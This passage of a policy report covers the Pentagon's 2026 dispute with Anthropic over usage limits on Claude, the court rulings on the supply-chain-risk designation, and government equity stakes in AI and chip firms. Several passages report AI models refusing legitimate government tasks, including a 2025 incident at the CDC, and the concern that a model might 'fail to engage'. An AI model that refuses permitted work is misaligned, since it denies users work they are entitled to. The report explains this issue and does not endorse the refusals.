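- Staff prefer tools the agency has not approved. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they used such tools.
- Nobody has tried to move the agency's data to another product.

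## Military contracts and who decides how a model is used

Like civilian agencies, military buyers have to settle price, data and exit terms, but they also need to know that a model will do what commanders ask. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on two possible uses of the company's Claude models, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence contracts. Federal courts in California and Washington have since reached opposite results under two different laws.

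### What the 2025 agreements bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The government may spend much less than that. Even the full $800 million would be small compared with the developers' other business, so the money alone gave the Pentagon little influence over them.

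The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contract papers and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis for tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. Under all four agreements, the companies and the Pentagon also exchange information.

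The Pentagon was therefore buying engineers' help as well as software. A company whose engineers help design a targeting tool will learn more about how the military uses its model than a company that sells a finished product, and its staff will have more opportunity to object.

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making a biological weapon. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's expanded agreement called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft and removed it after the company objected. The Intercept had requested only signed contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is therefore unclear whether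 the signed agreement included the wording, but OpenAI acknowledges that the Pentagon asked for it.

### How the dispute developed

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from emails and sworn statements. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. Those limits were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

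In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract, which left his negotiators little room to make an exception.

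Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts all winter with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either formally designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from covered government contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

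The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. He made formal determinations under two laws on 3 March. The government had never before applied the designation to a domestic company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). The court issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour on 26 March.

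The Pentagon's actions were hard to reconcile. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, then designated it a danger to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The military also kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This continued use is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the email, because Hegseth had allowed six months to change suppliers. Michael's email is much harder to explain if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might sabotage its own product.

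### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders must decide how the military uses its tools, within the law, because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool will work. The people who write a contract cannot foresee every operation, so someone has to interpret its limits later, possibly during a battle. Michael says Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone the company for permission to make an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would have needed a private company's approval to use a weapon in those cases.

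Officials were also alarmed when an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software supplier, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Michael has not identified any attempt to stop the operation. The episode gave officials a reason to ask for clearer terms, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere.

Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions, but argues that a supplier can decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. It had tested Claude and concluded that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it objected that lawmakers wrote the existing rules before AI changed what was possible. A promise to obey the law offers little protection where those rules are out of date. For instance, an agency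 might lawfully hold many separate records about each American, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people.

These positions conflict less than the public argument suggested. A supplier can refuse, and the Pentagon can then exercise an elected government's right to choose its tools by buying from someone else. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked. The courts had to decide whether it could also exclude Anthropic from other companies' defence work.

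Subcontractors make that question harder because the Pentagon can depend on Claude without buying it directly, when contractors build it into their own products. In November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, who need software they can use for that work. That is a valid reason to keep an unsuitable model out of particular defence products, but it does not justify ordering those contractors to stop using Claude for unrelated work. The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority for that order.

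Testing could settle some of the argument about reliability. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already test each Claude model before approving it. If a model made no improper refusals in 3,000 realistic tasks, its true rate of improper refusals would very probably be below one in 1,000. That result would apply only to tasks like those tested, and testing cannot settle whether a lawful form of surveillance should be allowed.

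### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth acted under two laws, usually known by their section numbers, that define supply-chain risk differently:

| | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C.) | Section 4713 (41 U.S.C.) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
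| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data in it |
| Main safeguards | Written finding that milder measures are unavailable, and an explanation to Congress | The same finding, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in an emergency |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, two to one |

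Judge Lin held that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly stated its terms. The government first claimed that the company might retain secret access to Claude, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users cannot inspect. Once the Pentagon installs a model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Lin concluded that the government's remaining complaint was a loss of trust, based largely on Anthropic's public criticism.

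She also found serious faults in the procedure. The Pentagon had not explained which milder measures it had considered, although the law requires it to tell Congress. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. His four-page memorandum was the government's entire written justification.

Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a hearing beforehand. Any one of her three grounds would support the result, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), so an appeal would have to overcome all three to succeed.

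A month later, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found that Anthropic's training could make Claude refuse tasks the government needed, and that section 4713 covered this risk. The central word was "manipulate", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic argued that the word referred to hostile acts because it is listed alongside sabotage. The majority read it neutrally, so a supplier that openly trains a model to refuse some requests can be manipulating its design, whatever the reason.

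Katsas thought the Pentagon reasonably worried that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused tasks for government users. In a 2025 incident that the government raised in California, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that training can interfere with public work, but it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaves.

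Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage and that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon threaten to designate any contractor that rejected its terms. Her warning matters to every leading developer, not just Anthropic, because they all train their models to refuse some tasks. The majority answered that an agency must still show a reasonable national security risk and find that milder measures are unavailable. Those requirements protect suppliers only if judges examine the agency's reasons closely.

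### Why the courts disagreed

Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" and section 4713 to "any person," which explains much of the split. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the appeals court held only that section 4713 does not require a hostile motive, and did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 does.

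The judges also differed on how Anthropic could limit the military's use of Claude. Lin described the usage policy as a contractual promise that the company had no technical means to enforce. Katsas considered what Anthropic could do while training a model. Both can be right, since a developer may have no control over a model already on a classified network but can still train its successor to refuse more requests.

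Other disagreements have little to do with the wording of the laws. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, while the appeals court majority concluded that officials were reacting to the company's rejection of an essential contract term. Lin also found that the lack of advance notice violated Anthropic's rights. The majority thought that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough, and that the Pentagon's failure to follow the usual steps had not affected the outcome, according to Mondaq.

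The evidence for retaliation is substantial, because Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the reasons for the increased risk. But the Pentagon had objected to the two limits for months before that publicity, so it probably also had a genuine contractual grievance. Ending the contract would have resolved that grievance, so the broader punishment is much harder to explain without the company's public criticism.

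### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company as arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

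The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. That makes a rehearing plausible, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The judges may also be reluctant to intervene during a war. When the court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

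The two sides have not settled. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, which goes beyond the two restrictions Anthropic had insisted on keeping in the negotiations.

For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can still use section 4713 to keep Claude out of its own contracts. If a military radar maker's contract included the exclusion, the company could not use Claude to write the radar's software, but it could still use Claude to answer civilian customers' questions. Mondaq advises contractors that they have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. By 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the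 formal order that Steptoe considers necessary to apply the exclusion broadly.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That would be many times the $200 million ceiling on its contract. Even so, investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller company that depended on defence work would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

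### What other suppliers accepted

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology on classified systems. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) lists them as SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about safeguards in the contracts. Hegseth's January instruction calls for "any lawful use" wording in all the contracts, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the texts whether any company also obtained a limit that binds the Pentagon.

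The exact wording matters, because a company can announce a limit that adds nothing to the government's existing duties. These examples are illustrative and do not come from the contracts:

| Possible contract wording | What it requires of the Pentagon | Who can change the limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | To follow existing law | Congress, or courts through interpretation |
| "Human control where Pentagon policy requires it" | To follow its own policy | The Pentagon |
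| "The parties do not intend mass surveillance" | Probably nothing beyond existing law | Nobody needs to, since it is only a statement of intent |
| "No mass surveillance of Americans" | To refrain even if a court would allow it | Both parties, by amending the contract |
| "No mass surveillance without the supplier's consent" | To ask permission each time | The supplier, case by case |

Anthropic wanted firm prohibitions, and the Pentagon objected most strongly to anything resembling a requirement for the supplier's consent. A firm prohibition gives the supplier less power than a consent clause, because both sides know the rule in advance. The two sides would still need to define "mass surveillance". Analysing 10,000 Americans' phone records might count, while searching those records for one suspect's number might not, and an agency could describe the same project either way.

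A developer can also build limits into the model. OpenAI reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business. A technical safeguard can prevent misuse that a contract merely forbids, but only if the developer may keep it when officials object. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, such a safeguard could also be grounds for excluding its developer. Companies therefore need the Pentagon to accept in writing any refusals they train into a model.

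The Pentagon could publish the contract clauses on permitted uses without revealing which operations use a model. Congress could then judge whether the limits were adequate and set its own rules on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Those rules would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself, whereas Anthropic's contract could not have stopped the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purposes.

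### Settling the terms before integration

Limits on how a model is used are easiest to negotiate before it becomes part of daily work. By the time the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses", it had been running Claude Gov for about six months and contractors had built products around the model. Changing the terms at that point risked heavy losses for both sides.

Negotiators should test their wording on difficult cases before they sign. For example, the contract should make clear whether the model may continue an attack that a human has already approved if a drone loses contact with its operator, and whether analysts may use the model on location data the government bought from a commercial broker. If the parties cannot agree on the answers, the Pentagon can choose another supplier while switching is still easy.

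Keeping several suppliers reduces the damage when talks with one fail, but only if their products can replace one another. Nvidia and Oracle mainly supply chips and computing services, so the Pentagon's eight agreements give it fewer than eight alternatives to Claude. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, or about 26 weeks, to remove Anthropic's products. If an office had 30 tools built on Claude and moving each one took an engineer 12 weeks, the work would take 360 engineer-weeks, or 14 engineers for the whole period.

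If the office spends two engineer-weeks per tool preparing and testing a second model in advance, moving each tool later might take only two more engineer-weeks. Three engineers could then finish in time. The preparation takes 60 engineer-weeks and saves 300 if the office has to switch, so it saves labour on average when the chance of switching is above one in five. It is worthwhile at much lower odds if a gap in service would endanger troops.

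The contract should also name someone to settle disputes, since neither party will trust the other to interpret the limits. A small panel with security clearances could decide within ten days whether the contract allows a proposed use. Existing uses could continue in the meantime, and the Pentagon could assign the disputed work to another supplier. The contract could let the commander decide in an emergency and have the panel review the decision afterwards. A supplier that thinks even these terms concede too much should decline the contract at the start.

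The agreement should require the developer to report changes in how a new model handles refusals, and let the Pentagon keep the old model until the new one passes the same tests. If the parties still cannot agree, either should be able to end the contract with enough notice to move the work. An official who negotiated the terms should not also assess whether the supplier is a security risk. The Pentagon did not follow its own rule on this, which would have required someone other than Michael to judge whether Anthropic was a security risk or just unwilling to accept the contract.

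## Taking an ownership stake

A government that takes shares in an AI developer, instead of just buying the use of its models, gets part of the company's future value and sometimes a say in its decisions. The second Trump administration has arranged or announced stakes in 41 companies, including chipmakers and mining firms, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. OpenAI has suggested that leading AI developers hand over shares too.

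### Shares, warrants and vetoes

Common shares entitle their owner to a proportional part of any dividend or sale price, and usually to one vote each. Preferred shareholders are paid before common shareholders when a company issues dividends or closes down, and convertible preferred shares can be exchanged for common shares if the company does well. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price until a set date. A golden share gives its holder a veto over named decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad, often with no claim on profits.

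Suppose a start-up is worth $1 billion. A government could pay $100 million for 10% of its common shares, pay the same for preferred shares that convert into 10%, or receive a warrant to buy 10% for $100 million later. Another company then buys the start-up, which has no debts. Ignoring the effect of issuing new shares, the government would receive:

| Sale price | Common shares | Convertible preferred shares | Warrant, after paying to use it | Golden share |
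|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60m | $6m | $60m | $0 | $0 |
| $1bn | $100m | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| $5bn | $500m | $500m | $400m | $0 |

With preferred shares, the government recovers far more if the company fails, but at the expense of the founders and other investors, who will want better terms in return. A warrant costs it nothing in that case, so officials often attach one to a loan. The golden share never pays anything, though its holder might have been able to block the sale.

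How the government gets its shares affects whether the company has more money to spend. If the government buys new shares for cash, the company has more to spend on research. If it converts a grant it has already promised into shares, the company gets no extra money, although it may get the money sooner. If the company gives the government shares, taxpayers pay nothing, but the company gets no additional money for research.

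The government must also decide who will hold the stake and when to sell it. A ministry that buys from the company or regulates it would have a conflict of interest if it also held the shares, which a separate fund may avoid. If officials fix a schedule of sales in advance, they don't have to guess when the price will peak, and it is harder to accuse them of trading on confidential information.

### What the United States got from Intel

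In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Intel said $5.7 billion would come from grants it had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) values the shares at $10.7 billion at the time, which implies a discount of about 17%.

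The stake is passive, with no board seat or special right to information, and the government must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. The government also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's share of its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%.

According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, the warrant covers up to about 241 million shares. At the 1 December 2026 price of $62.54, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $15.1 billion, at other shareholders' expense. This gives Intel a strong reason to keep its factories, even though the government cannot veto their sale.

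The stake's value fell from about $61 billion on 22 June to $24 billion on 6 November, according to Phillips (2026) in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*. By 1 December it had risen to $27.1 billion, three times the agreed price. But these figures include shares the government does not yet own. Intel issued about 275 million shares when the deal closed and set aside another 159 million to release as it received Secure Enclave payments. It released about 24 million of those in the nine months to late September 2026. The government therefore held roughly 300 million shares, worth about $19 billion at the December price.

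Under the original grants, Intel had to finish factories and reach production targets to get paid. The government dropped those milestones for the $5.7 billion and gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits. Taxpayers got a stake in Intel, but the government lost a way to make the company build what they were paying for, so the rise in the share price does not show that the deal was good policy.

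Intel also agreed under pressure. On 7 August President Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Eleven days later, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief that rejecting the deal could have unpredictable consequences, according to company notes cited in a shareholder lawsuit. Intel's lawyers say the directors negotiated better terms and got the money sooner. The defendants asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. Whatever the court decides, the price is a poor guide to what other companies would accept, because Intel needed the president's goodwill.

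In another 2025 deal, the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of convertible preferred shares in MP Materials, which produces rare earths and magnets, and received a ten-year warrant. Together, the shares and warrant would give the Pentagon about 15% of the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. The Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output, so it is both an owner and a source of revenue.

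The U.S. government took a golden share in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions. The share carries no right to profits, but Trump used it to keep the Illinois plant open. One golden share can therefore give a government more influence over a company than a tenth of its common stock.

### OpenAI's offer

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing a plan for leading American developers to put 5% of their shares into a public fund. One model for the fund was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends. OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*).

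Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports a more recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would raise that to $62.5 billion. But finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026) reports that investors had not yet completed the funding round at that price, and that OpenAI had hoped for at least $1.4 trillion in September.

Dividing $62.5 billion among about 340 million Americans would give each person $184. If the fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value every year, each person would get about $9 a year, compared with the $1,000 that Alaska paid each resident in 2025. Contributions from other developers would increase the payment, but it would still replace very little of anyone's lost wages unless the companies became far more valuable.

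A tax could raise similar amounts. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, so a 5% stake is a claim on 5% of the remaining 79%, or about 4% of profits before tax. Raising the tax rate on the same companies by four percentage points would give the government roughly the same claim. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested taxing relevant companies or capital gains to pay for income support. But a government can sell shares before a company makes a profit, while a profits tax raises nothing until then.

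### Senator Sanders's bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June 2026, would require companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would give the Treasury another 100 million, so an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. Companies that also have other businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

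The tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares. If a developer sold ten million shares to pay for a data centre, it would have to give the government another ten million. Investors would pay less for shares on these terms, so the bill would make it harder for companies to raise money for the next model.

Seven commissioners would vote the shares and choose directors. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety and other goals, even against the company's financial interests. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and it could not use its shares in rival companies to coordinate their behaviour.

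*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in the country more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but the fund may not have the cash. It could not be required to sell shares to make a payment. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are unprofitable.

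If the government owned half of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% annual dividend on its stake would be about $31 billion. OpenAI would have to pay its other shareholders the same amount, for a total of about $62 billion, which is more than its annualised revenue of $50 billion in November. Profitable chipmakers could make up some of the difference, but that would leave them less to invest.

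Sanders argues that the public should share in the profits because AI companies trained their models on the work of millions of people. This supports some public return but doesn't establish whether the stake should be 5% or 50%, and many of those people live outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders he wants the public to own shares but could not support a 50% stake. They also disagree about control, since Sanders wants the public to be able to stop harmful developments, which a small financial stake would not allow.

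### What Congress would have to do

Trump has endorsed public ownership without choosing a plan. In June he said that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Earlier that day his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had warned that nationalising AI would speed up a fusion of companies and government. In late November Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

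Trump ordered work on a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. But an executive order cannot create one, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Congress would have to establish the fund, decide who votes the shares and approve any payments to the public.

| Proposal | What it needs | Position in early December 2026 |
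|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 5% contribution | Probably an act of Congress, and agreement from other developers | Early talks reported in July, with no deal announced |
| Sanders's 50% share tax | An act of Congress | Introduced with one sponsor and sent to the Senate Finance Committee |
| Trump's public partnership | A plan, then an act of Congress to create a fund | Public statements only |
| A government stake in Nvidia | A way to acquire the shares | Raised privately by Trump, but not with Nvidia |

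BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action on Sanders's bill after its referral to committee, and the bill will expire with the current Congress in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, but their 56 Senate seats leave them four short of the 60 votes most bills need (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress can pass some tax measures with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto them.

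The Nvidia idea also has a practical problem. The government paid for its Intel shares with grants, but it has made no comparable grants to Nvidia, as The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes. To get a stake, it would have to spend new money, persuade Nvidia to give the shares away or offer something else in return. If it offered an export licence, it would be trading a security decision for shares.

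Congress may authorise stakes in other industries sooner. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would let the Pentagon buy shares until 2037 in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. Of the 41 companies with equity deals in Cato's count, 15 had completed them, four had partly completed them and 22 had only announced them.

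### Canada, Britain and India

Canada has gone further than the United States by investing directly in a developer. It committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models mainly for businesses. Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne called Cohere "a poster child" for state investment and said strategic companies need scale, according to BetaKit. Canada also plans a C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund and a smaller fund for growing technology companies.

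The investment is large for Canada, but the four biggest American technology companies spend more in a day. The money could help Cohere serve business and government customers, but not match the largest developers. Critics say the terms are opaque. Without knowing the price per share, the voting rights and any limits on Cohere moving abroad, Canadians can't judge whether they are getting a fair return or securing a domestic supplier.

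Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has backed Fractile, a British company designing chips to run AI models. A specialised chip company needs far less money than a frontier developer, so a small fund can make more difference to it. The fund's current terms do not help keep these companies in Britain, but a golden share could. The government already holds golden shares in two defence suppliers, Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, and uses them to limit foreign control of the companies.

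India could acquire a stake in Sarvam AI by converting its computing subsidy, reportedly worth about $11.5 million, into shares. If Sarvam were worth $1 billion at conversion, the state would own a little over 1%. That is too little to control the company, but the government would get something back if Sarvam became valuable.

### How well governments invest

Research on government venture capital (public investment in young companies) gives some support to the Canadian and British approach. Josh Lerner's *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (1999) compared firms that won US small-business research awards with similar firms over a decade. The winners grew faster, but only in areas that already had plenty of private venture capital. Firms that won several awards did no better than firms that won one. The awards were grants rather than equity investments, so the results show more about how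 governments choose companies than about the effects of public ownership.

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) uses data on investments from 25 countries. Companies with both government and private investors raised more money than companies with only private ones, and much more than companies with only government ones. They were also more likely to list their shares or be acquired. Markets with more government venture capital had more venture funding overall, which suggests that government money mostly added to private money instead of replacing it.

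Investors may have put money into these companies because they were already promising, a problem that also affects the research on Chinese government funds. A sale counts as a success for investors even if the buyer closes the laboratory or moves it abroad. The evidence favours minority stakes, taken alongside private investors, in young companies that are short of money. It does not support taking half of a company worth a trillion dollars, and it gives little support for accepting a gift from such a company.

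### Solyndra, Tesla and the rest of the portfolio

Some public investments will fail, so the terms on those that succeed matter. In 2009 the US Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar manufacturer Solyndra, and in 2010 it lent $465 million to Tesla. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 and cost taxpayers about $528 million. Tesla repaid its loan in 2013, nine years early, and the government received only the principal and interest.

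The Energy Department had a warrant for about 3.1 million Tesla shares at roughly $7.50 each, but it would have taken effect only if Tesla still owed money in late 2018. Tesla repaid its loan early, which cancelled the warrant. The shares were trading at around $90 at the time, so the warrant would have been worth about $255 million, or half the loss on Solyndra. Within months the shares passed $178, the price at which the warrant would have covered the whole loss.

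Mazzucato is right that better terms on the Department of Energy's loan to Tesla could have covered its loss on Solyndra. But if the department had demanded a share of the gains from every borrower, the strongest companies might have borrowed elsewhere, leaving the department with weaker ones. Officials setting such terms should watch which applicants withdraw.

The two companies alone also give a misleading picture of the programme. By late 2014 the department had collected about $810 million in interest on all its loans and expected losses of about $780 million. These figures leave out what the government paid to borrow the money, so the small surplus they imply was not a profit. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported an expected net cost of $2.2 billion over the life of the loans. The loans might still have been good value for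 taxpayers if they created useful industries, which interest payments do not measure.

The same applies to the current American stakes. Intel accounts for most of the money committed, so its gains could hide losses on dozens of smaller companies. An honest account would list each stake's cost and current value, subtract the government's borrowing costs, and report separately whether each company had built the factory or product that justified the deal.

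### Owning a company and regulating it

Kalash warned that a state may be less willing to restrain a company it profits from, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) makes the same point about limits on model releases. If OpenAI were valued at $1.25 trillion and its value fell by 4% after officials delayed a model, a 5% public stake would lose $2.5 billion.

The government could also favour a company it partly owns over rivals. DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would win a contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The Commerce Department already has such a conflict of interest, because it holds the government's Intel shares and controls chip exports.

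Non-voting shares solve only part of this problem. They stop officials from using ownership to choose a company's managers or shape what its models tell people. But a non-voting share loses as much value as any other when a regulator delays a product, so the government still has a financial interest in the regulator's decision.

An independent fund does more to keep the stake from influencing regulation, provided that its managers cannot contact regulators about the companies it owns and no regulator's budget depends on its returns. But the president would still know what the stake was worth. Trump has boasted that America's stake in Intel was worth more than $60 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. If the fund paid dividends directly to citizens, voters would also have a reason to oppose rules that reduced those dividends.

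If the government held equal stakes in every leading developer, as OpenAI proposes, officials would have less reason to favour any one of them. They would still have reason to favour the industry over people its products might harm, and to protect those developers from new competitors. A fund that invested across the whole stock market would weaken both incentives, because AI developers would be a smaller part of it, but the public would gain less if AI companies did unusually well.

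Politicians can influence a company's decisions even if the government owns no stake in it. The US government owned no stake in Nvidia when Trump and his officials helped persuade its board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. Governments can also control AI developers without owning them. A law that applies to every developer is a better way to stop dangerous releases than shareholder votes in a few, because the state doesn't need to profit from the companies it restrains.

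A stake makes more sense when public money helps a young company grow and the government wants a share of the gains. The government could limit the conflict of interest by holding non-voting shares through an independent fund, with published terms and a fixed schedule of sales. Legislators could look for favouritism by comparing how quickly regulators approve products from companies inside and outside the fund, and how often each group wins contracts without competition. They would need to see the agreements first. The Senate's defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days to send congressional committees the unredacted terms of its past investments, and Congress could extend that requirement to any stake in an AI developer.

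## Controlling release and access while companies stay private

Between June and September 2026, US officials used an executive order, a letter, a request and a voluntary agreement to influence how private companies develop and release their models. Only the letter legally bound a developer, but the request also delayed a major release.

### Many levers instead of one takeover

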